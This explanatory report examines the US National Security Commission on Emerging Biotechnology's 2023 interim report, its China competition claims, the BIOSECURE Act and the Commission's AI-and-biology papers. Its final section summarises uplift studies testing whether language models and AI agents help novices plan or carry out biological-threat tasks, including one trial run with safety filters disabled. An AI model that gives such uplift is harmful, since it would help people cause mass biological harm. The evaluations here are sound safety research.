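# The Interim Report of the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (December 2023)

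## What the interim report is, who wrote it and when

The US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB, or "the Commission") is an advisory body that Congress set up to study how advances in biotechnology affect American security. NSCEB's *Interim Report* (2023) is the Commission's first full account of its work. Its central claim is that the United States has led the world in biotechnology for about half a century and could now lose that lead to China. The Commission adds that artificial intelligence (AI) is speeding up the field. It concludes that Congress should act soon, and cites semiconductors and 5G mobile networks as warnings against delay.

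The main text runs to 35 pages. Another 22 pages of appendices include three draft bills, three letters about federal funding and a list of the federal agencies the Commission had contacted.

### The date

The interim report's cover is dated December 2023, but the Commission released it to the public slightly later. NSCEB's *2024 End of Year Update* (2024), issued on 31 December 2024, puts the release "at the beginning of 2024", and OODA Loop's *The Interim Report of the U.S. National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2024) puts it in January. Writers often misdate the report to December 2024, probably because the Commission promised in it to publish its comprehensive report that month. The Commission issued only one interim report. Its update counts 19 white papers among the year's output and no further interim report, and the National Academies' *Workshop Background Reading*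 (2024), which lists the Commission's recent publications, includes only the one.

The comprehensive report (the "final report") did not appear in December 2024 either. Congress had originally allowed two years from the Commission's legal start in late January 2022. By October 2024 the law evidently allowed three, because a bill Representative Ro Khanna introduced that month, U.S. Congress' *BioTech Innovation and National Security Continuation Act* (2024), would insert "and 6 months" after "3 years". Congress included the extension in the fiscal year 2025 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defence policy law. With Honor's *Passed FY25 NDAA Provisions* (2024), from an advocacy group that says it helped establish the Commission, identifies the provision as section 1084. The provision also set the Commission's closing date at 31 December 2026. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section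 236* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, says the law was enacted on 23 December 2024.

That moved the deadline from January to July 2025. The final report came out on 8 April 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2025). The Commission does not seem to have spent the extra months writing it, since BioCentury's *U.S. risks ceding biotech to China, commission warns* (2025) describes the report as complete in 2024. It may have sensibly waited for a new Congress and a new administration to take office, but that is a guess. The Commission gave no reason in its December update and only told readers to expect announcements in the new year.

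### The mandate and the commissioners

Congress created the Commission as an independent body in the legislative branch through section 1091 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2022. *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (U.S. Congress, 2023), the text of that section as posted on the Commission's website, ties the Commission's purpose to the "current and future missions and activities of the Department of Defense". It requires the Commission to consider matters including global competitiveness, investment, the workforce, the risks of military use, ethics, international standards, data sharing, and anything else the Commission thinks relevant to national security. The Commission can recommend laws and demand information from federal agencies, but it cannot make rules or spend money on programmes.

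Congress originally wanted the interim report within a year of the Commission's legal start, which meant by January 2023. The Commission could not realistically meet that deadline, because congressional leaders finished appointing commissioners only in December 2022. It held its first official meeting in April 2023.

The Commission had twelve seats. The chairs and senior minority members of the House and Senate Armed Services Committees filled eight, each choosing one sitting member of Congress and one person from outside it, and the party leaders of the two chambers filled the other four. The lawmakers were Senators Todd Young (Republican) and Alex Padilla (Democrat) and Representatives Stephanie Bice (Republican) and Ro Khanna (Democrat). They could introduce the Commission's bills themselves.

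Most of the outside commissioners came from defence and intelligence. Dov Zakheim had been the Pentagon's comptroller, Paul Arcangeli had run the staff of the House Armed Services Committee, Dawn Meyerriecks had been a deputy director of the CIA, and Alexander Titus had worked on biotechnology at the Defense Department. Angela Belcher is a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, had led the National Security Commission on AI. *New Biotech Commission Issues Interim Report* (McKenzie, 2024) notes that Congress modelled the biotechnology commission on that one. ExecutiveGov (2023) reported that Jason Kelly, co-founder and chief executive of the Boston biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, was chosen as chair, and Michelle Rozo, a former technology director at the National Security Council, as vice chair.

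Kelly chaired the Commission when the interim report appeared. Young had taken over by late September 2024, when he spoke as chair to the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, the industry's trade association. The Commission's home page lists eleven commissioners, and Kelly is not among them.

Of the twelve commissioners, Kelly had the clearest commercial stake in biotechnology. His company, Ginkgo Bioworks, had welcomed the law creating the Commission when it passed the Senate in December 2021. In the autumn of 2023, Kelly and fellow commissioners from both parties wrote to the Secretary of Commerce, the committees that write the federal budget and the Secretary of Defense, asking each to favour biotechnology in their funding. Two of the three requests concerned the Defense Production Act account, from which the President's budget proposed to spend $200 million on biomanufacturing (making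 chemicals, materials, medicines or food with living cells or their parts). Schmidt has a weaker tie as the founder of Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic venture whose 2022 strategy for the American bioeconomy the Commission cites.

None of this shows that Ginkgo gained anything. Congress had asked for recognized experts from private life, and many experts in this field work for companies. It also put commissioners under congressional ethics rules. Still, the head of a biotechnology company chaired a body that asked for public money for biotechnology, and the interim report has no section setting out the commissioners' financial interests. This is a reason to discount its more enthusiastic passages somewhat.

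### How the Commission gathered its evidence

After April 2023 the full Commission met every four to six weeks to hear from experts, and smaller groups of commissioners worked on topics such as misuse and supply bottlenecks. The staff began consulting more widely in May. NSCEB reports that by November this consultation had reached roughly 174 companies and trade associations, 60 federal government bodies, 51 international organisations, 33 universities and colleges, and 22 think tanks and publicly funded research centres or laboratories.

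That adds up to about 340 organisations in about seven months, and just over half of them are companies or their associations. No category covers patient, labour or environmental groups, though other categories may include a few. Several findings rely on statements like "Stakeholders confirmed to us", but the appendix names the federal bodies and none of the companies or universities, so outsiders can't check who said what.

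Consultation on this scale is a good way to learn what obstacles people face. In the letter to the budget committees, for instance, the commissioners describe an American company that uses biotechnology to make drug ingredients now bought from China. It was manufacturing in Europe because it could not find a suitable plant in the United States. The case is specific and believable, and the Commission cites a paper from the Federation of American Scientists and an industry report by the company Synonym to support the general point that the United States has a shortage of pilot plants for testing production at small scale.

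But Congress cannot learn from interviews how many companies are stuck in this way or whether a subsidised plant would ever pay for itself. The companies that would use such a plant also have an incentive to report a shortage. Meetings cannot establish how fast China is catching up or how likely a biological attack is, since those questions need data and technical assessment. The Commission concedes part of this, writing that the figures on biotechnology jobs are too limited to estimate how many workers the industry will need, and that the government knows too little about the state of the industry in general.

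By the time of the final report, the Commission's evidence had grown to include more than 1,800 consultations, classified material and site visits, according to the National Law Review's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's Final Report*. The Commission still seems to have emphasized industry. Young, in *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology*, describes the work as two years of "meeting with industry and academic leaders" and fact-finding around the country.

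### Definitions

The Commission defines biotechnology as applying science and engineering to the use of living organisms, their parts or their products, modified or not. It defines emerging biotechnology as using new knowledge, or existing knowledge in creative ways, to make novel biotechnologies. Both definitions are broad. Biotechnology includes insulin from engineered bacteria, a microbe that digests plastic waste and a tomato bred in the laboratory to resist a virus.

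Much of biotechnology depends on reading, writing and editing DNA, the molecule that carries an organism's genetic instructions as a long sequence of four kinds of chemical unit called bases. Reading DNA, or sequencing, means finding the order of the bases in a sample. Writing DNA, or synthesis, means building a new strand with a sequence that a researcher has specified. Editing DNA means changing, adding or removing bases in existing DNA, with tools such as CRISPR-Cas9.

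The interim report uses DNA writing to illustrate a "chokepoint", a technical area that is both necessary and in limited supply. A newer method, which builds DNA with enzymes, could produce longer, cheaper and more accurate sequences, and the country or company that first makes it work at scale might hold a strategic position. In December 2023 the Commission was still working out which technologies are chokepoints.

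The Commission's most influential definition is that of national security, which it takes to include national defence, economic competitiveness and geopolitical influence. It counts energy, food and critical supply chains as part of competitiveness. This goes well beyond the missions of the Defense Department, although Congress had invited it by putting competitiveness in the mandate and adding the catch-all at the end. The broad definition shaped the Commission's first actions. All three of its draft bills grew out of the reauthorisation of the Farm Bill, the main US agriculture law. It also endorsed a bill to exempt plant biostimulants, products that help crops grow or survive drought, from pesticide regulation.

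There is a fair argument for defining national security this broadly. Armed forces buy fuel, chemicals, medicines and food from civilian suppliers, and a country that cannot make them is exposed in a war. But the definition covers almost everything in biotechnology, so readers learn little about how urgent a proposal is when it is called a security measure. The Commission does not rank its topics, and it presents both a shortage of community college courses and the creation of new weapons as matters of national security.

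### The three-part plan

The core of the interim report is a 19-page chapter on what the Commission planned to do next. The first six or so pages cover preparing the government, about ten cover accelerating innovation, and three cover protecting against misuse.

The first heading covers how the government regulates, buys and understands biotechnology. The Commission's firmest finding here is that regulation is too fragmented. Under the Coordinated Framework of 1986, the Department of Agriculture, the Food and Drug Administration and the Environmental Protection Agency regulate biotechnology products using existing laws, many of them older than the technology, and a single product can fall under more than one agency. The Commission lists three possible solutions: amend individual laws, create one unified process for assessing new risks, or require the agencies by law to coordinate while each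 keeps its own review. It does not choose between them and asks for more feedback. It also complains that discussion of biotechnology in much of the Defense Department is overwhelmingly about bioweapons, and says it will spend the next year finding out how the department uses the technology.

In the part on innovation, the Commission begins by noting that private investment in biotechnology passed $23 billion worldwide in 2020, up 60 percent in a year, but that capital had since become harder to raise. It therefore wants to examine loan guarantees, tax incentives and joint ventures between government and industry, as well as shared biological data, training and the protection of intellectual property. It is "exploring", "considering" or "planning to examine" nearly all of these. The Commission also favors table-top bioreactors, which could make medicines near a battlefield, but acknowledges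 that they were still not in wide use after a decade of Pentagon-funded research.

In the short part on misuse, the Commission calls existing oversight "insufficient" and plans to assess how to turn good practice in DNA synthesis screening into formal rules. This screening involves checking orders for made-to-order DNA, and the customers who place them, for signs of danger. The Commission also plans to study public trust, past harms from biotechnology and incentives for researchers to take part in governance.

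The document is mostly a research plan, apart from the draft bills, endorsements and letters. McKenzie describes it in a news item as a set of initial policy recommendations, which fits those parts better than the rest. In *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition*, a prepared statement to another congressional commission, Rozo (2024) describes it more accurately as findings so far plus a plan for research.

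The interim report contains very little forecasting. The Commission imagines soldiers "fed, fueled, equipped, protected, and healed" with the help of biotechnology, and warns that China or others could use the technology for surveillance, for control of supply chains or for weapons. It gives no dates, probabilities or testable chain of events for either possibility. The Commission promises that in the following year it will examine how new technologies change the ease of "misuse scenarios", and will use scenarios to look for ways existing proposals could fail, for example through a lack of money, weak oversight or poor coordination between agencies.

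## The claim that China is closing the gap

The interim report's case about China fills one page, in a chapter called "China's sprint to close the gap". The report first describes how the Chinese government plans biotechnology from the top, recruits scientists through special programmes and spends relatively heavily on research. The government has given the field priority in its last three Five-Year Plans, which set national economic goals, and has invested billions of dollars. According to the Commission, it also wants to control global supply chains. It pursues "military-civil fusion", a policy of removing barriers between civilian and military research so that the armed forces can use what companies and universities discover. The Commission concludes that if the United States fell behind, China could one day turn its advances against Americans, and could also shape the world's norms for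 using biotechnology.

Most of this concerns what China's government wants. Planning, recruitment and spending affect what China can do, but a country can pay for research for years without catching up. The chapter never defines the gap or compares the two countries with figures, so a reader cannot tell how far behind China was, or in which fields. Elsewhere the Commission says it was still "mapping" American advantages and gaps against those of other countries. Congress later ordered an intelligence assessment of the same subject.

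### The sources behind the chapter

The chapter has five references, and one is about cyberattacks. The Commission supports its statement that China is positioning itself as a leader by citing a journal article on China's plans for its bioeconomy and the Critical Technology Tracker of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank. The tracker compares countries by their share of the most-cited research papers. It is the only source in the chapter that directly measures capability, but the Commission does not report any of its numbers.

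The Commission relies on a newspaper story from August 2023 for its claims about the Five-Year Plans and the billions of dollars. The story's headline is about Beijing using biotechnology to "woo" foreign business, which fits a little awkwardly with a picture of a country bent on control, though a government can want both. For its point about the military, the Commission relies on a 2019 Defense One article by Elsa Kania and Wilson VornDick about how China's military was preparing for a "new domain of warfare". The article is evidence of intent, and was four years old when the Interim Report came out.

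The sentences on talent recruitment, research spending, supply chains and military-civil fusion have no references of their own. Other chapters provide some of the missing references, including a 2019 paper on how Chinese companies acquire American technology, through legal means such as joint ventures and illegal ones such as hacking. On norms, the Commission argues that China offers poorer countries technology more cheaply and with fewer legal or ethical conditions, and cites two background pieces on China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme.

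The Commission gives writing DNA with enzymes as an example of a supply-chain chokepoint. The example explains how a country could use a technical lead as leverage over others, but it is not evidence that China has such a lead.

Still, Chinese plans deserve to be taken seriously. ITIF's *China's Burgeoning Biopharmaceutical Competitiveness Demands a US Response* (2026), from a Washington think tank, points out that China set similar goals for electric vehicles, solar panels, nuclear power and telecommunications equipment, and met them. These examples are all successes, however, and the Commission's own final report, NSCEB's *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (2025), describes China as still struggling to make advanced computer chips at scale.

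### BGI and genetic data

The interim report's most concrete example is BGI, a Chinese company and one of the world's largest genetic sequencing organisations. The example appears outside the China chapter, in a box on what NSCEB calls "data fusion". The Commission writes that BGI has a "demonstrated history" of working with the Chinese military, citing a 2021 Reuters investigation of BGI's collection of data from pregnant women. It also writes that BGI gathered massive amounts of genetic information around the world during the COVID-19 pandemic, citing the Washington Post and the New York Times.

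The Commission then rightly admits that it is "difficult, if not impossible" for outsiders to know how China uses these data or combines them with other data, and that this makes the threat hard to understand. This limits what the example can prove. The press reports support the claims that BGI had the data and had military partners, but they do not establish that the military received the pandemic data. The box also names no particular harm that could follow.

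The Commission was much more certain by April 2025, when its final report called companies such as BGI "functionally indistinguishable" from the Chinese state. The report cites a 2020 Chinese biosecurity law that requires companies to share "biosecurity data and materials" with a national bank, which might include all clinical trial data "if interpreted broadly". This could give the state a legal route to the data, but the argument still depends on how officials apply the law. The Commission's case is stronger on Xinjiang, where it says the authorities collected genomic data on millions of people to identify Uyghurs.

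The US government has since acted against BGI over alleged forced labour, which leaves open what happened to the genetic data. Tang (2026) reported in *US bans imports from 3 Chinese biotech companies over forced labor allegations* that customs officers would block goods from BGI Group and two companies it controls, BGI Genomics and MGI Tech, starting on 29 October 2026. The Department of Homeland Security alleges that the companies either buy materials from Xinjiang or work with the regional government on forced labour. BGI denies any forced labour, and China's government called the ban "political manipulation".

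### From "still ahead" to three years

In December 2023 the Commission described the United States as the leader and China as the challenger. In April 2025 it wrote that the United States was "falling behind in key areas" and had to act within three years or risk "a setback from which we may never recover".

The final report's summary is gloomier than a later chapter, where the Commission writes that for now the United States "enjoys the global lead". The Commission also credits the United States with more biotechnology patents, companies and Nobel laureates than any other country, and with capital markets four times the size of China's. These statements are compatible with the summary, since a country can lead overall and still lose ground in some fields.

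New evidence explains part of the change in tone. Chinese companies launched 28 percent of the world's clinical trials in 2023, up from 3 percent in 2013. They licensed out 33 drugs or other inventions in 2023, up from 15 in 2019. In a 2024 industry survey, 79 percent of American biopharmaceutical companies said they depended on Chinese contractors for at least some manufacturing. But several of the Commission's other figures were available before the interim report. The hundredfold rise in the market value of Chinese biotechnology companies ended in 2021, and China overtook the United States in international patent applications in 2019. Some of the change in tone therefore probably came from looking harder at an existing trend. The Commission had also read classified material by 2025, which outsiders cannot assess.

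The Commission gives no calculation for the three-year figure in its summary or introduction. The idea that the United States might never recover is even harder to defend. Chinese researchers went from writing 13 percent of the most-cited papers in synthetic biology, the engineering of living systems, in 2010 to 60 percent in 2023, and it isn't obvious why the United States couldn't make a similar gain.

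### Trials, licences, papers and factories

The Commission has since published the kind of comparison that the interim report lacked, in the staff paper *The Future of U.S.–China Biotechnology Competition* (December 2025) and in *U.S. vs. China* (June 2026). The table combines figures from these two documents and the final report.

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical trials in the World Health Organization's registry platform, 2024 | about 6,000 | more than 7,100 |
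| Share of most-cited synthetic biology papers, 2010 | 45% | 13% |
| Share of most-cited synthetic biology papers, 2023 | 7% | 60% |
| Pilot plants for biomanufacturing | three announced, none operating by June 2026 | partnerships with 43 companies to build them, announced in 2025 |

Faster regulatory approval explains much of China's lead in trials. Since 2018, a company there has been able to begin a trial unless the regulator objects within a set period, whereas approval used to take more than a year in many cases. The trial count gives a small study in one hospital the same weight as a large international one, and it doesn't measure whether the drugs work. China also has about four times as many people as the United States, which still runs roughly three times as many trials per person.

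The Commission's publications differ on how much foreign companies use China's faster system for clinical trials. Its staff wrote in December 2025 that foreign companies could in theory use it but mostly did not, since multinationals ran only 14.3 percent of trials there in 2024. Six months later the Commission wrote that "many" American companies were going to China for their first tests in humans. Both could be true if the shift is recent, and the staff paper notes that the multinational share has risen since 2019.

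Licensing is probably the most convincing measure, because Western companies spend their own money after examining the data. According to NSCEB, Chinese companies' share of licensing deals with at least $50 million paid upfront rose from 5 percent in 2022 to 42 percent in the first quarter of 2025. *The United States Cannot Afford Disarray as China Strengthens Its Biopharmaceutical Industry*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the value of drugs licensed from China to the West at $48 billion in 2024, fifteen times the 2020 figure. *Record Chinese biotech out-licensing meets rising US scrutiny* (Li, 2026) described a record level of deals in July 2026.

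The Commission's staff call this a rise "from near irrelevance to dominance", which overstates what 42 percent in a single quarter shows. Headline deal values usually include later payments that the buyer makes only if the drug succeeds. And a Chinese company that licenses out a drug gives a Western company the right to develop or sell it, so these deals are evidence of both Chinese strength in discovery and continued Western strength in getting drugs to market.

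The figures on papers are dramatic, but they cover only one field, and citations don't directly measure success at making products. On manufacturing, the Commission compares American plants that are not yet running with plants that the Chinese government has only announced. The state of the American plants is worrying even without the comparison. Congress provided $400 million over fiscal years 2023 and 2024 for a network of shared facilities, and by June 2026 none was open.

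American dependence on China for drugs looks much larger or smaller depending on what is counted. NSCEB states in its final report that the United States imports up to 90 percent of its most common medicines, such as ibuprofen, from China. It also states that China supplied at most 28 percent of American imports of active drug ingredients in any year from 2014 to 2022.

*Biopharmaceuticals* (2025), by SCSP, a think tank founded by commissioner Eric Schmidt, finds that the United States still leads in the early stages of drug development, but rates the field overall as "contested", with moderate confidence. Traders Union's *U.S. biotech retains innovation lead as China gains in trials and supply chain* reports a survey that puts China ahead in clinical development and supply chains, and the United States ahead in capital, talent, commercialisation and technology transfer. It also cites a Georgetown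 study that found the American share of early drug programmes fell from 48 percent in the 2010s to 37 percent in 2024.

The interim report's basic claim that China was closing the gap has held up well for medicines, and on some measures China has now passed the United States. There is much less evidence for the other things the Commission counts as biotechnology, such as materials, fuels and military equipment. The Commission's staff argue that profits from medicines pay for progress in these areas too, which is plausible, but they do not measure this effect.

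### The BIOSECURE Act

The BIOSECURE Act, the main law prompted by these worries, restricts federal business with certain Chinese suppliers. The 2024 version of the bill named five companies: BGI, MGI, Complete Genomics, WuXi AppTec and WuXi Biologics. Congress could not agree on it that year, according to Axios' *China is beating U.S. in biotech advances, report warns* (2025). The Commission then recommended a similar ban in its final report, and the act became law on 18 December 2025 as part of the NDAA for fiscal year 2026, according to Akin Gump's *BIOSECURE Act Becomes Law* (2025).

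The Act bars the government from contracting with any company that uses equipment or services from a "biotechnology company of concern" to fulfil the contract. It also covers federal grants. It does not apply to payments under Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes, as HLC's *BIOSECURE Act enacted to restrict U.S. transactions with "companies of concern"* explains. The final text names no companies. According to Ropes & Gray's *BIOSECURE Act Enacted* (2026), a company can qualify if it works in biotechnology and the Pentagon already lists it as a Chinese military company, or if the White House budget office designates it through a separate process.

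None of the bans applies yet. The budget office has until 18 December 2026 to publish its first list, according to Mondaq's *BIOSECURE Act What You Need to Know*. It then has 180 days to issue guidance, after which officials have a year to rewrite the federal purchasing rules. For companies on the Pentagon's list, the ban takes effect 60 days later, according to Tiber Creek Group's *Fiscal Year 2026 NDAA* (2025). If every step takes its full time, the ban will apply to those companies in August 2028, about four months after the Commission's three-year window ends.

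WuXi AppTec, a contract manufacturer that the Commission calls "the new Huawei", has already challenged its listing in court. The Pentagon added it to the military list on 8 June 2026, which made it a company of concern. WuXi called the decision "mistaken and baseless", as Serebrov reported in *Wuxi Apptec insists it's 'not a Chinese military company'*, and sued. A federal judge temporarily blocked the listing on 7 August, and the Pentagon removed the company in November. According to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says Pentagon Removed WuXi AppTec After Court Injunction* (2026), the judge said the department could list WuXi again if it explained its evidence accurately. The ruling is preliminary and doesn't clear the company, but it suggests that the government must document suspected military ties better than it did here.

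### The case against cutting ties

Scott Moore and Abigail Coplin, two academics who study China, made the opposing argument before the Commission began work, in ChinaFile's *Closing the U.S. to Chinese Biotech Would Do Far More Harm Than Good* (2022). They accept that China is becoming a biotechnology power, but argue that progress in this field depends more on international collaboration, especially between the United States and China, than it does in other high-tech industries. They describe Washington's response as "panic and punitive measures".

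A sudden break with WuXi AppTec, which by NSCEB's own account makes essential ingredients for drugs against leukaemia, lymphoma, obesity and HIV, could also leave patients without treatment. The Commission replies that this dependence is the danger, because China could cut off supply in a crisis, as it did with gallium and germanium in late 2024. A slow phase-out with replacement factories would address much of the concern about patients, but would do little for scientific collaboration. The Commission recognises some of the drawbacks. It wants export controls to be "surgical and nimble", and it acknowledges that small American companies often must choose between doing business with China and closing.

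Commercial pressure may weaken the restrictions. *Chinese pharmaceutical firms' cost advantages trump Pentagon blacklist* (Zhang, 2026) reports that after the Pentagon listed WuXi, analysts did not expect multinational drug makers to slow their work with Chinese companies.

A separate objection, a version of which appears in the interim report, is that talk of a race feeds mistrust. At the end of the China chapter, NSCEB warns that countries need to understand each other's civilian uses of biotechnology, because misreading them "could lead to escalation". It later promises to keep in mind that other nations could misinterpret American programmes. This is sensible, since research on defending against a pathogen can look to outsiders like research on using it as a weapon. Yet on the same page NSCEB says the United States "must win" the contest over norms, and the final report warns of genetically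 enhanced Chinese "super-soldiers". NSCEB still favours working with China "where prudent" on safety standards, but says China has repeatedly broken international commitments, including by withholding information early in the pandemic. It is difficult to establish whether NSCEB's language has made such cooperation harder.

American policy may also be harming US biotechnology in ways that have little to do with China. BioCentury notes that the Commission finished its final report before the Trump administration froze billions of dollars in research funding to elite universities, made deep cuts to in-house research at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and pushed out a quarter of the staff of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). SCSP credits the country's early-stage lead partly to NIH funding of about $48 billion a year. An FDA with fewer staff will also struggle to match China's speed.

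The Commission had already complained that federal research spending had fallen from nearly 2 percent of national income in the 1960s to 0.6 percent. In papers from December 2025, its staff found warning signs across American science and wrote that the three-year window was closing "far faster than anticipated". NSCEB cautions that these papers do not necessarily represent its official positions. Senator Young was milder the following June, saying in a statement from NSCEB (2026) that the country was "starting to fall behind on innovation and scale-up".

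It is too early to tell whether the cuts will matter more than China's gains. A drug often takes more than a decade to get from the laboratory to patients, so most treatments lost to grants cancelled in 2025 would not have reached patients until the late 2030s. Counts of trials and licensing deals in 2026 mostly reflect research that governments and companies funded years earlier.

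## What the Commission said about AI and biology

The Commission treated AI mainly as a way to speed up research. The interim report has about four pages on computing, data and related technologies, only about one of which is on AI itself. The main example there is predicting protein structures. A protein's shape largely determines what it does, and working out that shape by experiment is slow. AI systems can now predict it from the genetic sequence that encodes the protein, which helps drug developers design better molecules.

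The Commission places AI within "bioconvergence", the combination of biotechnology with other technologies. Robots and quantum computers could speed up biological research, and DNA could give computing a new storage medium. The Commission found that federal agencies lacked the policies and tools to encourage or assess this kind of work. The idea is loose, and the Commission's list of convergence areas runs from self-driving laboratories to synthetic organs. In December 2023 it had yet to decide which areas were the most promising.

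The Commission said that AI models need large, varied and accurate datasets, and that the government was losing some it had already paid for. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency ended two biological research programmes without handing the data to anyone with the money to preserve them. The Defense Department's position was that such data should not go into open or government-sponsored repositories once a programme ended. Congress could fix this problem fairly cheaply. The Commission also wanted to protect personal and commercially valuable data, and it left the balance between openness and security for later.

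The interim report covers safeguards for AI in one bullet point. The Commission writes that people could misuse advanced computing and that "we need to understand what protections could or should be adopted". It explains that other parts of the government had already studied AI's risks in depth, and that its own interest was in helping experts adopt the technology. The report contains almost nothing about how AI might help someone make a biological weapon.

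### The four staff papers

The Commission's staff gave more detail in January 2024, in four short white papers on "AIxBio", the Commission's label for AI in biotechnology. They were not official positions. The first three carry a notice that their content does not necessarily represent views the Commission has adopted, and the fourth describes its proposals as ideas the Commission "is considering".

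The main contribution of the NSCEB staff paper *Introduction to AI and Biotech* (2024) was to distinguish two kinds of AI tool. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, learns from vast amounts of text and answers in plain language, and anyone can use it. A biological design tool learns from biological data, such as genetic sequences, microscope images or the three-dimensional structures of molecules, and produces predictions or simulations. The staff thought only people trained in biology and computer science could use this second kind.

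NSCEB's *Emerging Technologies* (2024) gives examples of both kinds of AI and of other uses, including ProGen, a model that generates proteins not found in nature, tractors that monitor crops, and nearly 700 AI-enabled medical devices that the FDA had approved. The staff expected a "ChatGPT moment" for biological design tools. The first risk they listed was that the United States would fail to take advantage of AI. The second was inaccurate outputs that waste researchers' time, and the third was the creation of a harmful biological agent.

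### The grid of tools and users

The third paper, NSCEB's *Risks of AIxBio* (2024), sorts the risks by tool and by the user's skill, using a scheme adapted from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The table lists the risks the staff saw at the time.

| User | Large language models | Biological design tools |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur | Might wrongly believe they had all the knowledge needed to make a weapon | None of concern, since amateurs probably could not use the tools |
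| Expert | None of concern | Could design more harmful pathogens, or ones that evade screening or detection; small chance of designing something harmful by accident |

The Commission's staff concluded that language models "do not significantly increase the risk of the creation of a bioweapon" at that time. They reasoned that the models offered no information beyond what was already on the internet and could not provide the hands-on training that laboratory work requires.

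The grid's box for experts using language models is hard to make sense of. The staff list no risks there, but under "advantages" they include help with ideas for new pathogens or toxins. Such help is an advantage only to someone planning an attack or preparing a defence against one.

The staff cited an experiment by Mouton, Lucas and Guest at RAND, a research organisation. In the main part of the experiment, 12 teams of three played attackers planning a biological attack in one of four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two also had a language model. Each person could spend up to 80 hours on the task over seven weeks, and experts then scored the plans for viability. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that plans made with and without a language model did not differ significantly in viability.

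This supports the staff's judgement, but not strongly. The researchers tested planning rather than laboratory work, and with only a dozen teams they could have missed a moderate effect. The staff acknowledged that few empirical studies had measured the risk from any specific tool.

### What later trials found

The next large test had a similar result. OpenAI asked 100 participants questions about creating biological threats, and some answered with GPT-4 and some with only the internet. Chan and colleagues describe GPT-4's benefit as mild at most and not statistically significant. The staff were therefore probably right about the models of early 2024.

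Stronger models changed the results on written and computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments a set of difficult problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times higher for those with AI, and accuracy was over 17 percent with AI compared with about 5 percent without it. Novices with AI still got most answers wrong, but they beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The AI models often did better alone than the novices did with their help, which suggests that people were not getting the most out of them.

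The laboratory results are much weaker. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory, working without human guidance on tasks that modelled the steps of producing a virus. Of those with access to leading language models, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 percent of those with only the internet, a difference well within chance.

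There were signs of a smaller benefit. The group with AI got further through the procedures at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have had no effect or a sizeable one, but a huge effect is unlikely. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

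Hong and colleagues turned off the models' safety filters, so refusals do not explain the result. But the trial used models from mid-2025, and developers have released stronger ones since. Chan and colleagues also describe a later analysis whose authors think that researchers overstate the importance of hands-on skill, and that current models can accurately guide a user through a demanding virology procedure. A novice might still fail with accurate guidance, and a new laboratory trial would be the best way to settle the matter.

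AI developers are still running small planning studies. Reflection compared its new model with a rival, Kimi K3, for its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) by giving novices five hours to write a plan. Reflection acknowledges that the study had no laboratory component and that its results were not statistically significant. It has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

### Which parts of the grid held up

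The staff's view of amateurs using language models has partly held up. Laboratory skill is still a serious barrier, but it is no longer plausible that a chatbot adds nothing to an internet search. The one risk the staff listed, false confidence, is uncertain, since participants in the laboratory trial believed less strongly that AI was helping them in the eighth week than in the second.

"None of concern" is harder to defend for experts with language models. Chan and colleagues report that the leading model scored 43.8 percent on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, while virologists scored 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialities. They expect experts to gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting, and say that people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete novices. The grid omits this middle group, which may matter most. The test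 score does not show that the model can carry an experiment through, but better troubleshooting would probably help people with bad intentions too.

The assumption that amateurs cannot use biological design tools has weakened the most. The staff had already written that a future chatbot might operate these tools for a user. They called the prospect "far from a reality", but then mentioned a company that had just announced such a chatbot for its own employees. By March 2026, *Protein Design with Agent Rosetta* had presented an AI agent (a model that plans and carries out a series of steps with software), partly as a way to open protein design software to non-experts.

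The best measurement comes from Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*. They gave 15 language models a protein design project with potential for misuse. The project consisted of one planning task and eight practical ones, and 11 experts attempted three of the nine. Seven models refused every task. The two best, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Pro, each scored 0.88 out of 1 on planning, compared with 0.55 for the experts. They also did better than the experts at picking the most promising designs. The experts did at least as well as every model at running the design software.

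But Gemini 3 Pro was the only model to get every practical step fully right at least once in ten attempts, and it was unreliable on the steps that call for biological judgement. Multiplying its success rates across the eight steps, as Cai and colleagues suggest, gives it about a 3 percent chance of completing the whole project without a mistake, even when the researchers supply a detailed plan and the correct answers from earlier steps. All the work was done on a computer, and nobody made the proteins. So an amateur can now make considerable use of a design tool, but probably can't produce a finished and trustworthy design with it. The models tested date from 2025, and this barrier seems likely to fall sooner than the one in the laboratory.

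Other tests have had similar results. *ABC-Bench* (2026) compared AI agents with biologists who had a doctorate or equivalent experience, giving the biologists up to five hours for each task. Chan and colleagues report that every agent beat the median expert on all three kinds of task, and that a laboratory robot successfully assembled DNA using a model's instructions.

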